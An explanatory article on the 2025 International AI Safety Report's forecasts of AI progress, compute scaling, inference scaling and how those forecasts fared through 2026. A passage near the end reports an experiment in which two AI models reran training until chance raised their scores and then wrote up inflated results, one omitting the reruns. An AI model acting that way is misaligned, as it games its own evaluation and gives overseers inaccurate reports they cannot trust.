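# The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 and its capability forecasts

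## What was the report, and how did it state its uncertainty?

The International AI Safety Report surveys research on what the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, what harm they might cause, and which techniques could limit that harm. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). It came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. Bengio and his co-writers wrote it for policymakers, and much of it concerns how fast AI might improve and what risks would come with that improvement.

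### Mandate, authors and method

The countries at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, agreed to support a shared scientific account of the risks of advanced AI. Britain commissioned Bengio to deliver it and provided him with a secretariat at its AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page. The report follows the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to the government's launch notice, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* (2025).

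Bengio (2024) presented an interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, to the Seoul summit in May 2024. It was the work of 75 experts and came about six months after the report was commissioned. Bengio had kept companies out of that edition to avoid conflicts of interest, and then invited them to send evidence for the next one. Fourteen companies reviewed the full edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta but not OpenAI.

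Sources give the number of experts as either 96 or 100. The contributors' pages list 96 people: Bengio himself, 30 writers (counting the scientific lead and the lead writer), 32 senior advisers, and the 33 members of the Expert Advisory Panel. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), a notice from Bengio's research institute, also gives 96. The British government gave the number as 100, as did Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) in the abstract they posted with the *International AI Safety Report*, probably because they rounded. The government's launch notice also describes all 100 as nominees of 30 countries, but governments and international bodies chose only the advisory panel, to which 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated one member each.

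Several panel members worked for the governments that nominated them. They commented on drafts, but the writers collectively had full discretion over the content, and Bengio had final responsibility. Governments could therefore object to a sentence but not remove it, whereas the IPCC's member governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line.

The writers considered evidence published before 5 December 2024. Bengio added a Chair's note on the test results of OpenAI's o3 model, which the company announced after that date. Because the field moves quickly, the writers used work that had not been peer reviewed if it met other standards of quality, such as explaining its methods clearly and treating objections fairly. They recommended no policies, mentioned the benefits of AI only in passing, and did not cover how regulation might change the speed of progress.

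### The terms it used

The report covers only general-purpose AI, which it defines as AI that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. Those tasks can all be in one field, so the term includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, as well as ChatGPT. The definition is much less demanding than that of artificial general intelligence, which means possible future AI that would equal or surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks.

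Developers make general-purpose AI by training a model on large amounts of text, images or other data. During training, an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the model's predictions. The method is called deep learning because the model processes data through many layers. Inference is the later stage, when people use the trained model to produce answers. Both stages use computational resources, or compute. Researchers measure the compute of a training run by counting its calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Scaling a model means training it with more compute and data.

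Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts over many steps towards a goal with little human oversight, for instance by browsing the web or writing and running code.

### Slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly

The International AI Safety Report opens its chapter on future capabilities with its central finding, that general-purpose AI could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" in the coming months and years. Bengio and his co-writers held that expert opinion and the available evidence supported each of the three possibilities. They did not assign probabilities to them or set a boundary, such as a benchmark score or a doubling time, that would let a later reader distinguish rapid progress from extremely rapid progress.

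Bengio's interim edition of May 2024 had offered the same three speeds of progress. Its summary said that some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. The key findings of January 2025 give the range as slow to extremely rapid but leave out how strongly experts held their views.

The range reflected a dispute over whether developers could reach broadly human-level performance on most cognitive tasks by scaling up training and refining and combining existing methods, or whether deep learning lacked something that only new ideas could supply.

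Those who trusted scaling had two kinds of evidence. The first was scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it. As compute rises, language models' error at predicting the next word falls along a smooth, predictable curve. Such curves have held across million-fold to billion-fold increases in compute. The second was that AI systems had already overcome earlier limits. In 2019 GPT-2, then the most advanced language model, could not reliably write a coherent paragraph or count to ten. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, AI systems scored around 5% when researchers released it in 2021. Three years later OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8%, about as well as an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist.

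However, a scaling law is only a pattern in past measurements and may not continue beyond them. It also describes average error, which is a poor guide to particular skills. For example, large models could add big numbers accurately when prompted to work step by step, an ability that smaller models lacked and that was hard to predict from the scaling law.

The sceptics held that current systems rely at least partly on memory and lack common sense, causal reasoning and a grasp of the physical world. For example, a model may learn from its training data that Olaf Scholz was Germany's ninth Chancellor and still fail when asked who the ninth Chancellor was. In one study, researchers inserted clearly irrelevant sentences into primary-school arithmetic problems, and the accuracy of a preview version of o1 fell by 17.5%. Errors also grew faster with the number of reasoning steps than they would if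 each step had the same chance of error. Some models had seen benchmark answers during training, which makes their high scores hard to interpret.

The International AI Safety Report responded to this last point by arguing that memorisation in some cases does not rule out reasoning in others. It cited AI systems that had reached medal level at the mathematical olympiad on problems whose solutions were not in their training data.

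None of this evidence settles the dispute. Many earlier failures disappeared as models were scaled up, so a failure in a current model is weak evidence about future ones. Rising benchmark scores are also weak evidence of understanding if nobody knows how the model obtained them. Each camp could accept nearly all of the other's facts. In the interim edition, Bengio had already attributed the disagreement about the future to differences in how people interpret the past, and had added that the two views were not necessarily incompatible.

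The two views led to different forecasts. If AI needs a conceptual breakthrough, progress could be slow, because breakthroughs are rare and fitting them to existing hardware and software can take years. If scaling is enough, the speed depends on how long companies can keep finding money, chips, electricity and data. Two other developments supported faster forecasts. Models such as o1 had become more capable by using more compute at inference, which offered another way to improve models if returns from training declined. Developers had also begun using AI to build AI, though there was little research on how this affected the pace of progress.

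Given the contributors' backgrounds, it is less surprising that they did not agree. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, both known for warning that people could lose control of advanced AI, as well as the economist Daron Acemoglu, who has estimated that AI's economic gains over a decade will be modest, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a critic of inflated claims about AI. The writers included Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor, along with Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in compute. Many of the report's projections rely on Epoch AI's data. The chapter does not link any of the three speeds to a named contributor.

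### The evidence dilemma

Such a range makes it hard for policymakers to decide when to act. The International AI Safety Report called this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may impose useless or unnecessary measures, but one that waits for firm evidence may be unprepared or too late to prevent the harm.

The report illustrates the dilemma with cheating in schools and universities. Within a year, the use of general-purpose AI to cheat went from negligible to widespread. A school that waited for good data would have had it only after the habit had spread. The example shows how quickly a problem can grow, but its stakes are low, since schools can change how they examine students and recover. The dilemma is much harder where the harm is severe or irreversible, as with some risks in the report, such as biological attacks.

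The International AI Safety Report describes a partial solution that some companies and governments had started to develop. A developer can commit in advance to particular safeguards that take effect once tests show a dangerous ability, or a regulator can require evidence of safety before release. Both approaches postpone the burden of acting until there is some evidence, but they work only if tests detect the ability in time, and the report describes existing tests as spot checks that often miss hazards.

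### Could so wide a range be wrong?

The headline finding, that progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, ruled out only a standstill or a reversal. Few people expected either, so the finding has almost no content as a prediction. It is better understood as a description of expert opinion in late 2024, though a reader can fairly complain that it could have included how many experts held each view and how confidently.

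The rest of the report is easier to check because its claims are narrower. Some are numerical trends, such as that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. Others are conditional, such as that training runs would reach a stated size by the end of 2026 if that growth continued. A conditional claim can fail because the trend breaks or because the arithmetic is wrong.

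According to the report, most experts agreed that general-purpose AI could not yet perform useful robotic tasks such as household work, consistently avoid false statements, or independently carry out long projects such as several days of programming or research. These statements were about 2024, so later progress does not refute them. Unlike the three speeds, they give a fixed starting point for measuring that progress.

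### Criticism

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the report's advisory panel, objected in the interim edition that its tone was excessively negative. He worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take less notice. He also regretted the lack of attention to human rights assessments. The full edition has no section for dissenting views, but parts of it seem to answer him. One key finding begins "AI does not happen to us" and includes a warning that uncertainty can lead to fatalism, and the chapter on risk management mentions human rights impact assessments as a useful tool.

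Another complaint came from Alistair Knott of Victoria University of Wellington, who wrote in his seminar slides, *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, that the report was supposed to inform discussion at the Paris summit but that this "didn't happen". This criticizes the summit at least as much as the report.

### What came after

Annual editions proved too infrequent to keep up with AI. Models that reason at length before answering were new in January 2025 but had become everyday tools by autumn, and *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article in Transformer, explained that shorter Key Updates would be published between editions. The *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published on 15 October, covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published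 on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

The second full report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. Its announcement by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) says that 29 countries nominated panel members, again alongside the UN, the EU and the OECD. The United States, whose 2025 nominee had come from the Department of Commerce, was the one country missing this time. According to Bengio, the US government commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. Its reasons remain unclear. China took part in both editions.

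In the report itself, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) partly addressed the complaint about the wide range by including four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They described what AI could do in each. If progress continues at its recent pace, for example, AI systems in 2030 can complete many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person a month. They gave no probabilities for the four scenarios, but they also cited a pilot study in which forecasters estimated how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among generalist forecasters with strong records.

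The second report covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops the first report's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly because a new UN body was about to take up the broader questions. The UN General Assembly had created this body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025, with 40 members from all regions of the world. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, days before a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. It covers seven domains, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, and restates the evidence dilemma almost unchanged, saying that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

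The panel also publishes short briefs on urgent matters. It announced the first, about a security breach by AI agents that summer, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose work the panel assesses. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a second UN dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

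## How far did it expect training to be scaled up, and has it been?

Experts disagreed about whether more compute would overcome the weaknesses of AI models, but they could measure how fast compute was growing. The International AI Safety Report collected estimates of that growth, extended them to 2026 and 2030, and discussed what might stop it.

### What a scaling law measures

Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed, averaged over a large amount of text. A model that correctly predicted every word with certainty would have a loss of zero.

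Scaling laws commonly relate this loss, L, to compute, C, by the formula L = E + a/C^b, where E, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. Since b is small, large reductions in the rest of the loss take far more compute. If b is 0.15, for example, halving the part of the loss above E takes about 100 times the compute.

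A lower loss can reflect better grammar, more facts or better arithmetic, so it does not show which abilities a model has gained. Abilities can also appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes the whole task about 1% of the time, but at 98% per step it succeeds about 67% of the time.

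Loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show that a model's loss is only loosely connected to its overall capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released his company's figures on 22 November, and Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) that had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It doesn't include the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the model for solving problems.

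### The growth rates and the projection

The report's main estimate was that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. Better chips let a dollar buy only about 1.35 times as much computation each year, so developers had to roughly triple their annual spending to sustain that growth. Of the five growth rates they listed, Bengio and his co-writers were least certain about the one for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance.

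The table compares these rates with later ones from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* and *AI energy use*, and from the second report, by Bengio and colleagues.

| Input | Yearly growth in the January 2025 report | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4x | 5x, average since 2020 (Epoch AI) |
| Training data | 2.5x | 2.5x (Bengio and colleagues) |
| Energy for training | 3x | 2x for power, as of 2025 (Epoch AI) |
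| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 2x to 6x (Bengio and colleagues) |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.3x | 1.49x for performance per dollar, since 2023 (Epoch AI) |

The two energy figures are not directly comparable. Power is the rate at which a training run uses energy, so total energy grows faster than power if runs also get longer.

The International AI Safety Report projected that, if recent trends continued, developers would train models with roughly 100 times the compute of 2023's largest models by the end of 2026, and 10,000 times by 2030. Its baseline was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Fourfold annual growth would multiply compute by 64 from the end of 2023 to the end of 2026, or by about 180 if counted from GPT-4's release, and the report's figure lies between the two. At the same rate, compute would reach 10,000 times the baseline after about 6.6 years, which is late 2029 counting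 from GPT-4's release or the summer of 2030 counting from the end of 2023.

Efficiency gains of threefold a year for three years would multiply the 100-fold growth in compute by 27, so "effective compute" would grow 2,700-fold by the end of 2026. Effective compute is the compute that a developer using the older methods would have needed for the same result. Hardware efficiency is not counted separately because the growth in compute already includes it.

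The 2,700 figure is a rough guide because small errors in a yearly rate compound. With the second report's range of 2x to 6x for efficiency, it could be anywhere from 800 to about 22,000. The two factors also overlap, since some new methods help large models much more than small ones. Effective compute, like loss, does not show which abilities a model will have.

### Four physical limits

The report took its main estimates of what could stop this growth from a 2024 analysis by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI. They examined power, chips, data and communication between chips.

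If power use kept growing at its current rate, the largest training run of 2030 would need 1 to 5 gigawatts. One computing company had recently bought a data centre with a 960-megawatt power supply. The International AI Safety Report concluded that energy would probably not slow the growth of training before the end of the decade, depending on investment and policy.

Chip factories take three to five years to build, but a single AI company can buy a large share of existing chips. One estimate put any one company's share at 10% to 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. Sevilla and colleagues calculated that by 2030 chip production could support a training run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's, ten times what the trend required.

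It was less certain that there would be enough data. By 2030, developers might use up the text that people have written on the internet. Adding images, video and sound might provide enough for runs between a thousand and ten million times the size of GPT-4's, but nobody knew how much a model learns about one kind of data from another. Developers could also train models on text written by AI. This worked well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but it was unclear whether it would work in fields such as medical research, where checking an answer can take months or years of experiments.

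The fourth limit is the time chips take to exchange results, which they must do at each step of a training run before starting the next. Adding chips shortens the calculations but not the exchange, so beyond some size the extra chips mostly wait. Estimates of the size at which this makes a run impossible ranged from 10,000 to ten million times that of GPT-4's training run.

Training a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030 appeared possible under all but the lowest estimates for data and communication. The International AI Safety Report therefore considered growth at this pace likely feasible until then, though not guaranteed. It said shortages of data, chips, capital or local energy would probably make such growth infeasible after the 2020s. It left open whether the returns would justify the expense.

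### How large training runs became

Epoch AI's table of *Compute-intensive models* lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a training run 100 times as large would use 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. As of September 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 24 times the compute used for GPT-4 and about a quarter of the projection.

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, when the report's trend of fourfold growth a year from GPT-4's release implied a training run about 25 times the size of GPT-4's. Growth was therefore on schedule until then, but more than a year later Epoch AI had found no larger run. Epoch's headline growth rate of 5x a year is consistent with this because it is an average since 2020, which includes the rapid growth of earlier years. If compute had grown fivefold every year since GPT-4, the largest run at the end of 2026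 would be about 400 times the size of GPT-4's.

Epoch AI may be missing larger runs. The New York Times estimated in October 2026 that OpenAI used nearly 10²⁷ calculations to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That is almost 48 times as many as GPT-4 required, or about half the projection.

Anthropic's runs were much smaller. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That limit is under five times the compute used to train GPT-4. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reported that many used far less. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and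 Fable, to have used more. He suggested 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | Estimate in *Compute-intensive models* |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 5 | Anthropic's statement, in 机器之心 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10²⁷ | almost 48 | New York Times estimate, in Parekh |
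| Projection for the end of 2026 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 100 | January 2025 report |

These figures are uncertain because developers rarely disclose their compute. Epoch AI estimated the compute for Grok 3, Grok 4's predecessor, from its training time on 100,000 chips and from xAI's remarks about how it compared with earlier models. It labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning they should be accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30 respectively. For some models, Epoch AI inferred the compute from benchmark scores. Those estimates cannot be used to test whether more compute leads to better scores, because they assume that it does.

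*AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) states that no company has directly reported the compute of any leading model, and that almost none of the leading models of the past year has even a rough outside estimate. If the figure for GPT-6 Astra is wrong by a factor of three, its true compute could be anywhere from 16 to 140 times that of GPT-4. The projection may therefore have come true without anyone outside the company being able to confirm it.

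### Why the largest runs stopped growing so fast

Developers found better uses for their compute. The second report noted that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on a range of benchmarks. The report also found that most of AI companies' spending on compute went to research and development. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies spent heavily on experiments to find the best training methods before committing to a long and costly run. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Developers had also begun to put more compute into reinforcement learning and into running models for longer.

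Ritchie explained that if compute is driving progress, AI can advance only as fast as companies build chip factories, data centres and power lines. If better methods are driving it, there are far fewer limits and progress could be much faster. McCandlish's disclosure is evidence that methods matter a great deal, though it does not separate improvements in pretraining from those in later stages.

It also complicates regulation. Some proposals for international agreements would have governments monitor large concentrations of chips, assuming that nobody could train a dangerous model without them. backslashN, who started the LessWrong thread, feared that this assumption might already be false. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. The International AI Safety Report had already warned in January 2025 that the uncertain rate of algorithmic progress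 matters for policies that rely on monitoring compute.

### Data centres and chips

In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (December 2025) estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do the equivalent of about 70 GPT-4 training runs in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, to more than double that number by the end of 2026. A single site could then carry out the projected run, which would use 100 times GPT-4's compute, in about three months if its owner used the whole site for it. The hardware for such a run therefore probably existed, and the apparent shortfall has more to do with how companies chose to use it.

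By November 2026, Colossus 2 had the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The largest site by power was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates the power capacity of the site's computing hardware at 1,037 megawatts, more than the average electricity use of San Diego. About 80% of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle is already at the bottom of the Safety Report's range for the largest training run of 2030, although a data centre usually does many jobs at once. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2028.

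The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is about 3.3x a year, a little below the 4x a year that the report assumed for training runs. The world's supply of new AI chips is growing more slowly. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024.

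Training runs that grow fourfold a year would take up a growing share of the world's AI compute. There is still room for this, since Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of that compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Growth from longer training runs may end sooner. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warned that a limit on their length could slow the trend after 2027.

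### Money, opposition and delay

The report cited a forecast that the largest training runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* based this on costs that had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years. The second report put the cost of the largest runs at about $500 million in early 2026, with the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, reports that the record cost had risen about tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. That is about twofold a year, the low end of the earlier trend. The forecast could still come true in 2027.

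A single training run costs little compared with the data centres. Epoch AI estimated that data centres typically cost $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so a site for a five-gigawatt run would cost $220 billion. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Fortune reported that Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The company's revenue from July to September was $17 billion.

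Companies can meet such commitments only if revenue grows quickly or investors keep lending, and in late 2026 investors became more cautious. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. Reuters reported that investors worried about how companies would finance AI, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

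Local opposition to data centres had also grown. On 3 November, US voters sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by CNBC's count. Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The report had listed local energy supply as a likely bottleneck only for the years after the 2020s, and it did not discuss public opposition as a limit on scaling.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Nesov guessed that this run would use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 70 times as much as GPT-4. If the run takes three months, as GPT-4's did, Anthropic could not have finished it by the end of 2026 even without the delay.

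## What did it expect of models that reason for longer and act on their own, and what followed?

The International AI Safety Report attributed most recent progress to larger training runs and better training methods. It also described inference scaling, a newer way to improve AI by letting a finished model use more computation on each problem. The report said this could bring further advances in science, software engineering and planning. Companies were investing heavily in AI agents, which still tended to fail when a task required many steps.

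### How inference scaling works

One way to have a model reason for longer is to have it write a long chain of thought, the intermediate steps it works through before it answers. Each step can build on what the model has already written, so it can split a problem into parts, try an approach and drop it if it fails. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, worked this way. It learned largely from its own chains of thought, based on whether they had led to success or failure.

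Another method is to have the model answer the same problem many times and then select one answer, such as the most common. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Someone still has to pick out the right answer, which is easy if a computer can check the answers, for instance by running a program to see whether it works, but hard for legal advice. Taking the most common answer fails whenever the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one.

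Two studies of such techniques found that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the computation used, so each tenfold increase in computation gives a similar gain. In another invented example, a model scores 40% on a test when it writes 1,000 words per question, 50% with 10,000 words and 60% with 100,000. The second ten-point gain takes ten times as many extra words as the first. The pattern must eventually break down, since no score can exceed 100%.

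Other ways of improving finished models took much less compute. A review of 16 methods, including better prompts and access to software tools, found that they generally needed less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. They improved models about as much as five times more pretraining would have.

### What it costs to use

Longer reasoning makes each answer more expensive. Users of some models, including o1-mini, cannot read the chain of thought, so they see less text for the same price.

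The price of a fixed level of ability was falling fast. A million words from GPT-3 cost about $25 in 2022, while a year later Llama 2 7B, a model with similar benchmark scores, produced them for almost $1. Better hardware explains part of the fall, and smaller profit margins may explain some of the rest. The size of the drop also depends on which benchmark defines "similar". Longer reasoning can cancel out the saving, because if the price per word falls 25-fold but a model writes 25 times as many words, the answer costs the same.

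### What models and agents could do in 2024

The clearest evidence that longer reasoning helped came from GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that people without PhD-level expertise get wrong even with internet access. GPT-4 scored 33% in June 2023, slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 49% in May 2024, and a preview of o1 scored 70% four months later, about what experts with a PhD in the relevant field score.

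Agents were less impressive. In a study of 77 tasks, from exploiting simple website flaws to training machine learning models, leading models succeeded at nearly 40%, about the same as people limited to 30 minutes per task. o1 made partial progress on two of seven hard tasks in AI research and development.

Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues (2024) compared AI agents with expert engineers on research-engineering tasks that typically take engineers eight hours. The International AI Safety Report gives two different accounts of the result. According to its text, agents did better than the experts on tasks shorter than eight hours and worse on longer ones. According to its figure caption, agents did better when both had two hours or less, and the experts did better when both had eight hours or more.

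The caption is the better description, because Wijk and colleagues varied the time allowed rather than the tasks. This means the agents could make progress on eight-hour tasks, and did so faster than people, but gained less from extra time.

### The Chair's note

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, two weeks after the report's cutoff for evidence. One of its most striking results was on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. François Chollet, who created the test, reported that o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. That is a gain of about five percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation. OpenAI also reported that o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no earlier model had passed 2%.

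In the Chair's note, Bengio called one of these results a breakthrough on "a key abstract reasoning test" that many experts, including himself, had thought out of reach until recently. He took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and that inference scaling might overcome earlier limitations. He also noted that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, showed that researchers were lowering the cost of such models.

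The report's account of the best available models was therefore out of date before it was published, only eight weeks after the text was finished. Its explanation of how models were improving held up better, since it had already identified inference scaling as a promising method. Bengio cautioned that nobody outside OpenAI knew how o3 performed on open-ended work. In late 2026, benchmark scores were still least informative about that kind of work.

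### Benchmark scores since then

By February 2026, longer reasoning had become a standard way to improve models. In the second report, Bengio and colleagues concluded that it had brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Improvements increasingly came from work after a model's initial training, though larger training runs still helped. But abilities remained "jagged". Models that answered expert-level science questions still had trouble counting the objects in a picture, and agents struggled to recover from basic errors in long tasks.

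Several benchmarks that were hard in 2024 are now almost useless for comparing the best models. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, 2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports a recent score so high that errors in the benchmark may account for much of the gap to 100%. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that models' scores rose from about 20% to nearly perfect in fifteen months.

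Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic disciplines, has remained a useful test for longer. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, and Anthropic published the later score with its November 2026 models.

| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (high-quality subset) | 45%, August 2024 | 93.9%, Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
| CORE-Bench | about 20%, 2024 | nearly 100%, fifteen months later |
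| Humanity's Last Exam | 8%, early 2025 | 74.2%, Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, November 2026 |

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Sceptics had pointed out in 2024 that high scores can come from memorised answers, but this hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, had no earlier proof to memorise. The new proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct the day after its release. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge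 Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### The abilities that were missing in 2024

The three abilities on the report's list were useful robotic work, consistent accuracy and the completion of long projects without help.

The tests described so far all take place on a computer, so high scores on them are not evidence that a robot could do housework. In 2024, general-purpose AI could plan a robot's movements but could not control the robot well enough to be useful. One obstacle was data, because collecting examples of robotic actions generally meant running physical robots. Researchers had started to get around this by training models on ordinary video. In February 2026, the second report still listed reasoning about physical space as a weakness.

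AI still does not consistently avoid false or misleading statements. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described an Epoch AI experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a better way to train models. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and both reported inflated results. Fable 5 had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted its reruns. It was unclear whether the models were deliberately cheating or confused, but either way a person had to check everything.

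The third item, long independent projects, has changed the most.

### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to attempt it. They then run an agent on the tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a human expert needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

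The curve is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b were 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of only 3 hours. The difference matters because a 50% success rate is a low standard for most work.

In METR's measurements, as Favaro and Clark reported them, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half, and in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. The horizon of the best models had recently doubled about every four months, rather than every seven as before. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR considered its own tasks too few and too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

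Progress was faster than some careful forecasts. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours two and a half months after its predecessor.

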